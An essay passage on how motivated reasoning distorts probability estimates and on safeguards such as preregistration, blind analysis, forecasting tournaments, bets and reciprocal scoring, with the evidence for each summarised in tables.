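The case for numbers is strongest when events will soon show who was right. Forecasters can then learn from their scores, and Friedman's study suggests that rounding their answers loses useful information. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones for this reason, if the question measures something important. In 2024, Metaculus users gave a 96 per cent chance that AI would match human intelligence by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams.

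Without feedback, a bare probability deserves much less weight, because a listener can't tell from the number alone whether the estimate was careful or motivated. It may still be the best summary of what someone thinks. The published steps are more useful than the total. Critics found the factor missing from the cryonics estimate, and the weak points of the *AI 2027* model, because the authors had shown their working. If the authors had said only that revival was "unlikely" or that powerful AI was "coming soon", critics would have had less to correct.

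The same figures can also be used to end an argument. If a politician says that experts put the risk at 3 per cent but leaves out the assumptions, listeners can't examine the reasoning behind the number. Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to publish their process and evidence, and they praise the 2022 tournament for doing so. They think policymakers should ignore surveys that merely combine researchers' answers.

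Even with a full list of factors, people can focus on the wrong thing. One writer on the EA Forum compares this to sitting down at a poker table without knowing what a card game is. The player could assign probabilities to his confused guesses about what will happen next, but he would do better to ask about the rules. Similarly, people who disagree over whether to give a step a probability of 20 or 30 per cent may have overlooked a disagreement about whether the step belongs in the calculation, in which case it is better to postpone estimating than to refine the numbers.

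### Ranges as a middle course

Someone who thinks that 3 per cent sounds too exact can say "between 0.1 and 10 per cent". Philosophers call such a range or set of credences an imprecise probability. Using one avoids the assumption, which Masrani rejects, that a single number can express the strength of every belief. It also lets a listener tell how well the speaker understands a question, since a person might say exactly 50 per cent for a familiar coin and 20 to 80 per cent for a question about the feet of ancient mathematicians.

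A single number can hide a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster finds three models equally believable, and their estimates of a risk are 0.01, 0.1 and 10 per cent. A proper scoring rule rewards her for reporting the average, about 3.4 per cent, although two of the three models give a risk of 0.1 per cent or less. A listener would learn much more from the range, or better still from all three figures.

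Ranges make decisions harder, however. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million if some accident occurred. It is worth buying if the chance of the accident is above 1 per cent, but the estimate is a range from 0.1 to 10 per cent. Someone who plans for the worst case will buy it, while someone who acts only if every value in the range justifies the purchase will not. The midpoint, about 5 per cent, favours buying, but the geometric mean of the two ends is exactly 1 per cent, at which the expected saving equals the cost. Someone who wants a particular answer can therefore reach it by choosing a suitable rule, without shading the probability.

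New evidence may not narrow a range of credences. If the range is 10 to 50 per cent and the new evidence has a likelihood ratio of three, the range becomes 25 to 75 per cent, which is wider. Someone who starts with a range of 0 to 100 per cent will keep that range whatever she learns.

A wide range also makes a forecaster hard to prove wrong. The Brier score needs a single number, so it cannot score a forecast of "between 1 and 90 per cent". Readers can also quote whichever end of the range they like. Forecasters can reduce these problems by giving a best guess along with the range, so that others can score them, and by saying what evidence would change that guess.

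Sometimes a range is enough to make a decision. If the safety measure cost only $50,000, it would be worth buying at any risk above 0.05 per cent, so people who put the risk at 0.1 per cent and 10 per cent could agree to buy it without settling their dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend AI policies that suit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. The reader who questioned their confidence added that the policies should also help if the risk is high. Cheap precautions may pass both tests, but an expensive one may be worthwhile only if the risk is towards the top of the range, and then people have to argue about how likely that is.

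## Proposed safeguards and how well they have been tested

People who argue about probabilities can make it harder for their wishes to influence the answer by changing how each person calculates, how a group combines its estimates, or what happens to people whose estimates prove wrong. Researchers have tested several of these methods carefully, but nearly always on questions whose answers were known within months.

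### Fixing the inputs before seeing the total

An analyst who adjusts her inputs after seeing the total can stop as soon as she gets a total she likes. To prevent this, she can write down her formula, a best guess and a range for every input, and her reasons before she calculates anything, then post the list or give it to a colleague. If she later finds a mistake, she can still correct it, but she reports both the original and corrected totals.

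Scientists do something similar when they preregister a study, which means publishing the plan for an analysis before seeing the data. The plan must be specific enough for readers to tell whether it was followed. "We will use a reasonable discount rate" allows both 3 and 15 per cent, so a better plan would be "we will use 5 per cent and also show the total at 3 and 10". The blog post *It's Ariely time* (2024) describes a preregistered experiment whose results section read as if everything had worked as intended. Readers who compared it with the plan could see that the plan was too vague to be useful, and that the researchers had either ignored it or not reported the analysis it called for. Preregistration didn't stop the researchers from searching for a good result, but it allowed readers to detect that they had.

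Even a precise plan leaves room for bias, because the analyst knows which way each input pushes the total. The medical-device consultant could have fixed every parameter on the first day and still favoured the device, since he knew that assuming a longer-lasting benefit would make it look better.

Publishing a range with each best guess makes bias slightly easier to detect. If an input could be anywhere from 20 to 60 and the best guess is 55, readers can see that the guess is near the top of its range. They can then count how many of the guesses fall towards the end that favours the conclusion; about half should if there is no bias. An analyst can still hide bias by shifting the ranges too, but then she has to defend the ends of the ranges as well as the guesses.

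### Hiding the answer during the checks

In blind analysis, researchers can't see their real results until they have nearly finished analysing them. Until then, the computer displays the results with random noise, a constant shift or scrambled labels. In 2015, the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter called for wider use of the method. MacCoun told Stanford News (2015) that particle physicists and cosmologists adopted it because they happened to notice confirmation bias in their own work, not because their fields were especially prone to it. Researchers may do more analysis after seeing the real results, but they must label it "post-blind" so that readers know to trust it less.

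The method is meant to keep an analyst from ending her search for bugs because the answer looks right. If a colleague multiplies the total in a charity's spreadsheet by a secret number between a quarter and four, and the analyst sees 12, the true total could be anywhere from 3 to 48. She can still check that doubling the costs halves the result, and find a formula that is wrong. But she can't tell whether the programme has passed the bar for funding, so she can't use that to decide when to stop checking.

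Blinding suits large data sets better than short lists of guesses, because someone with eight guesses can multiply them in a minute and work out the secret number. For guesses, hiding the purpose of the estimate is more practical. For example, a colleague can estimate how many households still use a water filter after two years without knowing which charity is asking or whether it hopes for a high number.

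*Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project* reports an experiment in which 120 teams answered the same questions with the same data. Sixty-one teams preregistered their analysis, and the other 59 were blinded, meaning they developed theirs on an altered version of the data. The blinded teams departed from their plans less often and in fewer respects. The evidence for this was strong, with a Bayes factor (a kind of likelihood ratio) of about 71. Blinding took about as much time as preregistration.

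A team that has already handled the data, even in altered form, can write an analysis plan that fits the data and is less likely to need changes later. That is useful, but it does not necessarily make the team's answer less biased. MacCoun himself said that scientists should test blind analysis like any other treatment, measuring both its drawbacks and its benefits.

A simpler rule is to give every result the same checks. For example, an analyst might decide beforehand to rebuild the total from scratch and have a second person read the formulas, whatever the answer is. She can still evade the rule by going through the checks faster when she likes the result. Equal checking would have made little difference in Ferman and Finamor's experiment, because the job applicants checked too little overall and only slightly unevenly.

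### Explaining how the other side could win

The most obvious remedy for one-sided thinking, asking people to be fair, doesn't work very well. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports that prompting people to think about how the opposite of their belief could be true corrected bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In one experiment people judged new evidence about a social issue, and in the other they tested an impression of someone's personality. The prompt worked both as a direct instruction and as materials that made the opposite easier to notice. Kunda's account suggests why, since people who reason towards a wish already think they are being fair. An instruction to consider the opposite gives them something definite to do.

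The technique is less reliable when people care about the answer. Markman and Hirt (2002), in *Social Prediction and the "Allegiance Bias"*, gave 150 students the same statistics about an upcoming football game between Notre Dame and Miami. Some students were fans of one of the teams, and the rest supported neither. Two thirds of the students had to imagine that a particular team had won and explain how. Everyone then predicted the result on a scale from 1 (Miami will very probably win) to 13 (Notre Dame will very probably win).

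| | Explained a Notre Dame win | Explained nothing | Explained a Miami win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notre Dame fans | 9.7 | 8.7 | 9.1 |
| Fans of neither | 9.3 | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| Miami fans | 6.0 | 6.4 | 5.9 |

Explaining the rival's victory did not noticeably change the fans' predictions. Their explanations were weaker and full of qualifications, and 10 of the 37 fans who had to explain a rival victory went on, unprompted, to explain why their own team would win. "Statistically, Miami should win the game. I don't believe so," wrote one Notre Dame supporter, who trusted the coach. Fans also remembered more of the facts that suited their team, as Kunda's theory predicts. The experiment had only about 17 people in each group, so it could have missed a moderate benefit, but the table shows no sign of a large one.

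Among the students who supported neither team, predictions differed by more than three points depending on which victory they had explained, although they had all read the same facts. Similarly, someone with no view about a charity who spends an afternoon explaining how it might fail will probably become too pessimistic about it. Explaining several outcomes is safer. For people who do have a view, an opponent can judge whether the explanation is serious, much as the moderator did in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk.

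Markman and Hirt then asked 44 fans of Indiana University's basketball team to predict a game against Michigan. Some expected to discuss their prediction with a graduate student in a taped, face-to-face conversation. On another 13-point scale, where higher numbers favoured Indiana, fans who expected no discussion averaged 8.0. Those who expected the student to be an Indiana fan averaged 8.6, and those who expected a Michigan fan averaged 7.7. Fans who did not know which team the student supported averaged 5.1, and their written reasoning considered more points of view.

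The difference is large, but there were only about 11 fans in each group. It is also unclear whether 5.1 was the right answer. These fans expected their own team to lose by nearly three points, and they may have overcorrected, since the experiment had no neutral students to compare them with. Still, the idea is easy to try. A writer who posts an estimate on a forum where everybody shares her hopes is like the fan who expected to meet another Indiana fan. An editor could instead tell her that someone will review her estimate, but not reveal who until she has finished.

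### Estimating alone and then together

Groups can protect themselves against copied errors by collecting everyone's estimates before anyone speaks. The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, does this in rounds. Experts answer alone and anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise. This prevents cascades, and nobody has to contradict a famous colleague in public. But the experts' estimates still won't be independent if they learned the subject from the same few blogs.

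The best evidence on how forecasters should work together comes from the Good Judgment Project, one of five university-based groups that competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years, in which participants gave probabilities for 199 outcomes, such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office as Italy's prime minister before 2012.

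In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, or to join a team of up to 25. They also gave some people about 45 minutes of training in probability. It taught them to look at how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for errors such as overconfidence and confirmation bias. The table shows average Brier scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of the period when a question was open. The project's scale runs from 0 to 2, so a constant forecast of 50 per cent on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

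| First year | No training | Training in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Worked alone | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Alone, but saw others' forecasts | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Worked in a team | 0.33 | 0.30 |

In the second year, the researchers put the 60 best forecasters into five elite teams. Over the same part of the time a question was open, these superforecasters scored 0.19, against 0.28 for ordinary teams with training. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that a training course of less than an hour improved scores by 6 to 11 per cent in each of four years.

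Random assignment makes this strong evidence that training and teams improve short-range forecasts. It is weaker evidence that they reduce confirmation bias, because the course taught many things at once and any of them could have produced the improvement. The teams also had extra lessons in criticising each other's reasoning, so their advantage over people who worked alone isn't purely due to working together. Few participants can have cared much about the answers to most of the questions, so training that helps people forecast Berlusconi's resignation may help them less with estimates about their own charities.

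The scores in the table are also averages of individual accuracy, so they don't show whether seeing other people's forecasts made the group's combined forecast better or worse. Mellers and her co-authors mention the risks of "herding" and cascades.

The way the project combined forecasts can also amplify errors that forecasters share. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that training, teamwork and better recruits each contributed about 10 per cent to the project's advantage, while better statistical methods added another 35 per cent to the accuracy of a simple average. One of these methods pushes the average towards 0 or 100 per cent, because each forecaster has only part of the evidence and would be more confident with all of it. Squaring the odds, for instance, turns an average of 70 per cent into 84. This helps if people have different evidence. If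 they all say 70 because they read the same article or hope for the same thing, the right answer stays at 70 or lower, and the method moves the average away from it.

### Whether tournaments moderate political views

Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes asked whether forecasting could change people's attitudes as well as their accuracy. People often make stark political claims, such as that Donald Trump will start a ruinous trade war or that he will save factory workers from disaster. The study's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018), suggests that people who must turn such claims into probabilities and keep track of their accuracy may become less polarized.

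*Why good forecasters become better people* (Harford, 2018) describes an experiment on whether taking part in a forecasting tournament moderates people's political views. Researchers recruited people for a tournament lasting many months, then randomly assigned some to take part and others to a control group that made no forecasts. One question was whether Trump would announce in his first 100 days that the US was leaving the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement. By the end, the forecasters held more moderate views on a range of policies than the control group did, and they thought their political opponents were less extreme.

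This is better evidence than noticing that forecasters tend to be moderate, since moderate people may be more attracted to forecasting. However, participants reported their own attitudes, according to a summary by Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts and training. People who have spent months practising nuance may describe themselves as moderate because it now sounds better. The summary also compares non-forecasters with participants who "actively engaged" in forecasting. If that leaves out people who lost interest, the two groups may have differed for reasons other than the forecasting.

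A moderate view isn't always more accurate. If the evidence on a policy strongly favors one side, a person who moves from that side to the middle moves away from the evidence. Harford makes a similar point about centrism, and adds that this cure for tribalism takes months.

### Scores, bets and outside reviewers

Public scoring gives forecasters a reason not to be vague or boastful. Tetlock and colleagues point out that "might happen" can mean anything from 10 to 90 per cent, and that people whose predictions fail can say that the event almost happened or is merely late. A forecaster who gives a probability of 80 per cent and a date can't use those excuses. Tetlock and colleagues suspect, but did not show, that people in polarised debates would make more cautious claims if they had to compete in forecasting tournaments.

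In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) directly tested whether scoring makes people more accurate. They asked 1,284 people to forecast ten things about four weeks ahead, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They told one group that the five most accurate people would each win $100, and a control group that five winners would be drawn at random. The typical person in the scored group was more accurate by about 0.2 standard deviations. The gain and the prize were both modest, and the participants had no obvious reason to want a particular oil price.

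Forecasters can game scoring by choosing easy questions or by exaggerating to win a contest. They can also avoid being scored at all, which is easy for anyone who writes mainly about the distant future.

A bet between two people gives each a reason to state a probability they believe. Someone who believes a claim is 80 per cent likely to be true should be willing to risk up to $4 to win $1 on it. If she refuses, she may not believe her estimate, though she may also dislike gambling or distrust the person who will decide the winner. She can also accept the bet without believing her estimate if the stake is too small for her to miss.

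A bet on human extinction has the further problem that the winner can't collect. One solution is for the sceptic to pay now and the worried person to repay a larger sum later if humanity survives. Suppose the sceptic pays $100 and could otherwise earn 5 per cent a year. After ten years he would want at least $163 back. Someone who puts the risk of extinction in that time at 20 per cent should accept any repayment up to $204, because she may never have to make it. But if a bank would lend her money at 5 per cent, she has no reason to offer the sceptic more than $163, however high she thinks the risk is, so her refusal to offer more would be little evidence of her credence.

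Tetlock and colleagues suggest that opposing camps can also stake their reputations, by agreeing in advance how far each will change its mind depending on a study's result. For example, psychologists who disagree about general intelligence could have agreed to adjust their confidence depending on whether a standard reasoning test predicted success in the IARPA tournament. The two camps in the AI risk project made commitments of this kind.

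Outside reviewers can catch what an organisation would rather not see, if someone else pays them. Murrie's forensic experts favoured the side they thought was paying them, and so did the medical-device consultant, even though his contract protected his independence. Payment from a rival or a hostile donor would be no better, because it could bias the reviewer against the organisation.

As one remedy for motivated reasoning in effective altruism, Zhang proposed that the movement as a whole pay for critical reviews of its main organisations. Most such reviews came from the organisations themselves or from people close to them. He left Open Philanthropy off his list because so many organisations and researchers depended on its money that he did not think an independent critique was realistic. The safeguard is therefore weakest for the organisation that makes the largest decisions.

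Zhang also wanted organisations to reward internal dissent, and the movement to keep its debates open and public. He thought people should work on their own biases, but not rely on that as the main defence. He considered advising more members to take jobs outside the movement, but hesitated because he shared the convenient belief that work inside it did a great deal of good. He was not confident in any of these remedies and mentioned a "graveyard of failed attempts" to fix the movement's problems.

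Nobody has run a trial of Zhang's list. Outside reviews can miss errors, as happened with GiveWell's chlorine dispensers. The prize-winning critique did not identify the error in the number of users, which was discovered only through tests of people's water.

Zhang also proposed teaching newcomers scepticism and recruiting more people with unusual backgrounds and worldviews. An experiment with 518 members of the public gives some reason for caution about such recruitment. In *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments*, Chen (2023) asked them to forecast matters such as carbon dioxide levels, poverty and armed conflict. He then showed each person the forecasts and reasons of five supposed teammates, which he had adapted from experts' real answers to be either similar or varied.

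Seeing varied rather than similar views from teammates made no significant difference to the accuracy of the one-year forecasts, and accuracy did not clearly improve after people saw either kind. Those who saw similar views changed their forecasts more often, perhaps because five people in agreement are hard to ignore. A uniform group might lead newcomers to conform in the same way. But the participants read only a few paragraphs from strangers and could not argue with them, so the result is weak evidence about what a sceptical colleague can do over several years.

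### Scoring people on what others will say

None of the scoring methods described so far helps with a forecast for 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes reciprocal scoring, which scores people on how well they predict other people's forecasts. An organiser recruits forecasters with good records and randomly divides them into teams that can't communicate with each other. Each person then predicts the median forecast of the other team. The organiser can score everyone within days and pay those who came closest. Reciprocal scoring is one of several measures that the paper calls "silver-standard", as opposed to the gold standard of what actually happens.

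In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, Scott Alexander explains how rewarding people for guessing others' opinions could help an organiser learn about the world. People who can't communicate need an obvious answer to settle on. If each team expects the other to aim for the most accurate answer, that is the natural one to choose.

But people rewarded for agreeing can settle on more than one answer. *Reciprocal Scoring* gives the example of Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if they all agree. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after building a careful model. Once they all choose the same answer, none of them can gain by changing theirs alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful work, they have to do it too. The method therefore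 depends on recruiting some people like Anna and making sure the others know about them.

Even hard-working forecasters can have a reason to conform. Suppose a forecaster believes that a risk is 20 per cent but expects the other team's median to be 3 per cent. She will score best by answering 3 per cent. If everyone on both teams privately believes 20 per cent but wrongly thinks that the others believe 3, they will all answer 3 and get perfect scores, which would seem to confirm the lower estimate.

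For example, in 2022 superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would win gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. Suppose another forecaster put the chance at 50 per cent but knew how superforecasters think. Under reciprocal scoring, she would have done best by answering about 2 per cent. AI did win gold, so her honest answer would have earned a Brier score of 0.25, compared with 0.96 for the conforming answer (lower is better). Karger and colleagues rely on forecasters with strong records partly because they see no reason to expect such people to be biased. On this question the superforecasters were biased, or at least badly wrong in the same direction.

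The method can also lead people to ignore what only they know. If a forecaster finds an important article in a language that few people read, under this method she should disregard it unless she expects the other team to find it. The proposed solution is to use large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5 per cent. But people who read the same websites don't search independently, and communities with shared blind spots need such articles most.

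Friends on opposite teams could agree on their answers. Organisers can make this harder by keeping the teams anonymous, or by using more than two teams and scoring each person against someone chosen at random.

### How reciprocal scoring did in tests

The experiment with 1,284 people also tested reciprocal scoring, in which a third group would win money for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. This group was about as accurate as the group scored on real outcomes. The typical members of these two groups were 0.52 and 0.53 standard deviations better than the control group's average, while the typical member of the control group was 0.34 better. (A few very inaccurate people made the control group's average worse than its typical score.) On a second measure, which covered the whole range of each forecast, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring on real outcomes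 (p = 0.03) but still better than no scoring.

This is good evidence that the method motivates people to make an effort. It doesn't show that the method works for questions about 2100, because the superforecasters on the panel were competing for an accuracy prize on questions that would be resolved within the month. The participants were therefore predicting the forecasts of people who were trying to predict the truth. In a tournament about the distant future, all the participants are predicting each other's forecasts, and those forecasts are never checked against outcomes.

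Karger and colleagues also tried the method on questions that nobody can ever settle directly. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters estimated how many American lives policies such as a mask mandate or a three-week stay-at-home order would save from COVID-19. The teams worked separately but ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83.

Agreement between separate teams is encouraging, but both had read the same epidemiological models and news. Their death forecasts, the only part of the exercise tested against actual outcomes, were too low. The median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and 110,000 in 2021, while the actual figures were about 379,000 for 2020 and 317,000 for just the first nine months of 2021. The teams could still have been right about which policies would help most, and Karger and his co-authors argue that the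 ranking looks good in hindsight.

The proposal itself advises trusting such scores only where they reduce random scatter or bias, or help to predict real events. It recommends asking every long-range question twice, once for the forecaster's own belief and once for her prediction of the other team's median. The organisers of the 2022 tournament on existential risk collected both. This limits the damage from conformity, because a forecaster can give 20 per cent as her own belief and 3 per cent as her prediction of the other team's median. But only the second number can earn a prize, so she again has nothing at stake when she states her own belief.

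### Three safeguards on one estimate

Suppose a charity's analyst multiplies eight factors and estimates that a water-filter programme produces $6.10 of benefit per dollar spent. The true figure is $1. Two of her factors are accurate, and the other six contain the errors below.

| Distortion | Inflates the total by | Safeguard that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| She raised two factors by 25% each after a disappointing first total | 1.56 times | Fixing the inputs in advance |
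| She leaned 25% high on three others from the start | 1.95 times | Independent estimates from people who don't know the purpose |
| A faulty survey doubled the share of families using the filters | 2 times | A public forecast, scored against a new survey |

If she had published her inputs before multiplying them, the total would have been $3.91. It would still have included the three optimistic guesses, because she made them before she saw any total, and it would still have relied on the faulty survey.

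Suppose she also asks five colleagues to estimate those three factors alone, without telling them what the numbers are for. If their errors are random, their median should be close to the truth, and the total falls to about $2. If they guess the purpose and share half of her optimism, the total falls only to $2.80. They can't help with the survey, because they would all look up the same one.

To catch that error, the charity has to publish a forecast that could turn out to be wrong, such as that 60 per cent of families will be using their filters after a year. If a new survey shows that only 30 per cent are using them, the total falls to $1. This is the most reliable of the three corrections, but it comes last, after the charity has spent a year's money.

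All three safeguards would miss a factor that was never on the list. If half the families would have bought a filter anyway, the programme produces only 50 cents of benefit per dollar. Neither the colleagues nor the usage survey would reveal this, but an outside reviewer might. If the charity chose this programme because it looked best out of thirty, the charity should also shrink the estimate, even with honest inputs.

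The table below rates the evidence for each safeguard.

| Safeguard | Fault it addresses | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing inputs in advance | Adjusting inputs to reach a total | Moderate for exposing changes, weak for preventing bias |
| Blind analysis | Checking until the answer looks right | Moderate for keeping to a plan, untested for bias in estimates |
| Checking every result equally | Missing errors that suit expectations | Weak, and the measured bias is small |
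| Considering the opposite | Ignoring contrary evidence | Moderate in general, poor for people with a stake |
| Expecting to face a reader of unknown views | Writing for a friendly audience | Weak (one experiment with 44 people) |
| Independent estimates before discussion | Copied errors and cascades | Strong in theory, but only if people's sources differ |
| Training in probability | Overconfidence and neglect of past cases | Strong for short-range forecasts |
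| Forecasting in teams | Missed information and unchallenged reasoning | Strong for short-range forecasts |
| Taking part in tournaments | Political polarisation | Moderate, from self-reported attitudes |
| Public scoring | Vagueness and lack of effort | Moderate to strong where answers come soon |
| Bets | Stating numbers one doesn't believe | Weak, and impractical for extinction |
| Outside reviewers paid by someone else | Errors that suit the organisation | Moderate, from cases and not trials |
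| Varied viewpoints | Shared blind spots | Weak (no gain in accuracy in one brief experiment) |
| Predicting others' forecasts | Lack of feedback on distant questions | Moderate for effort, untested for accuracy about the distant future |
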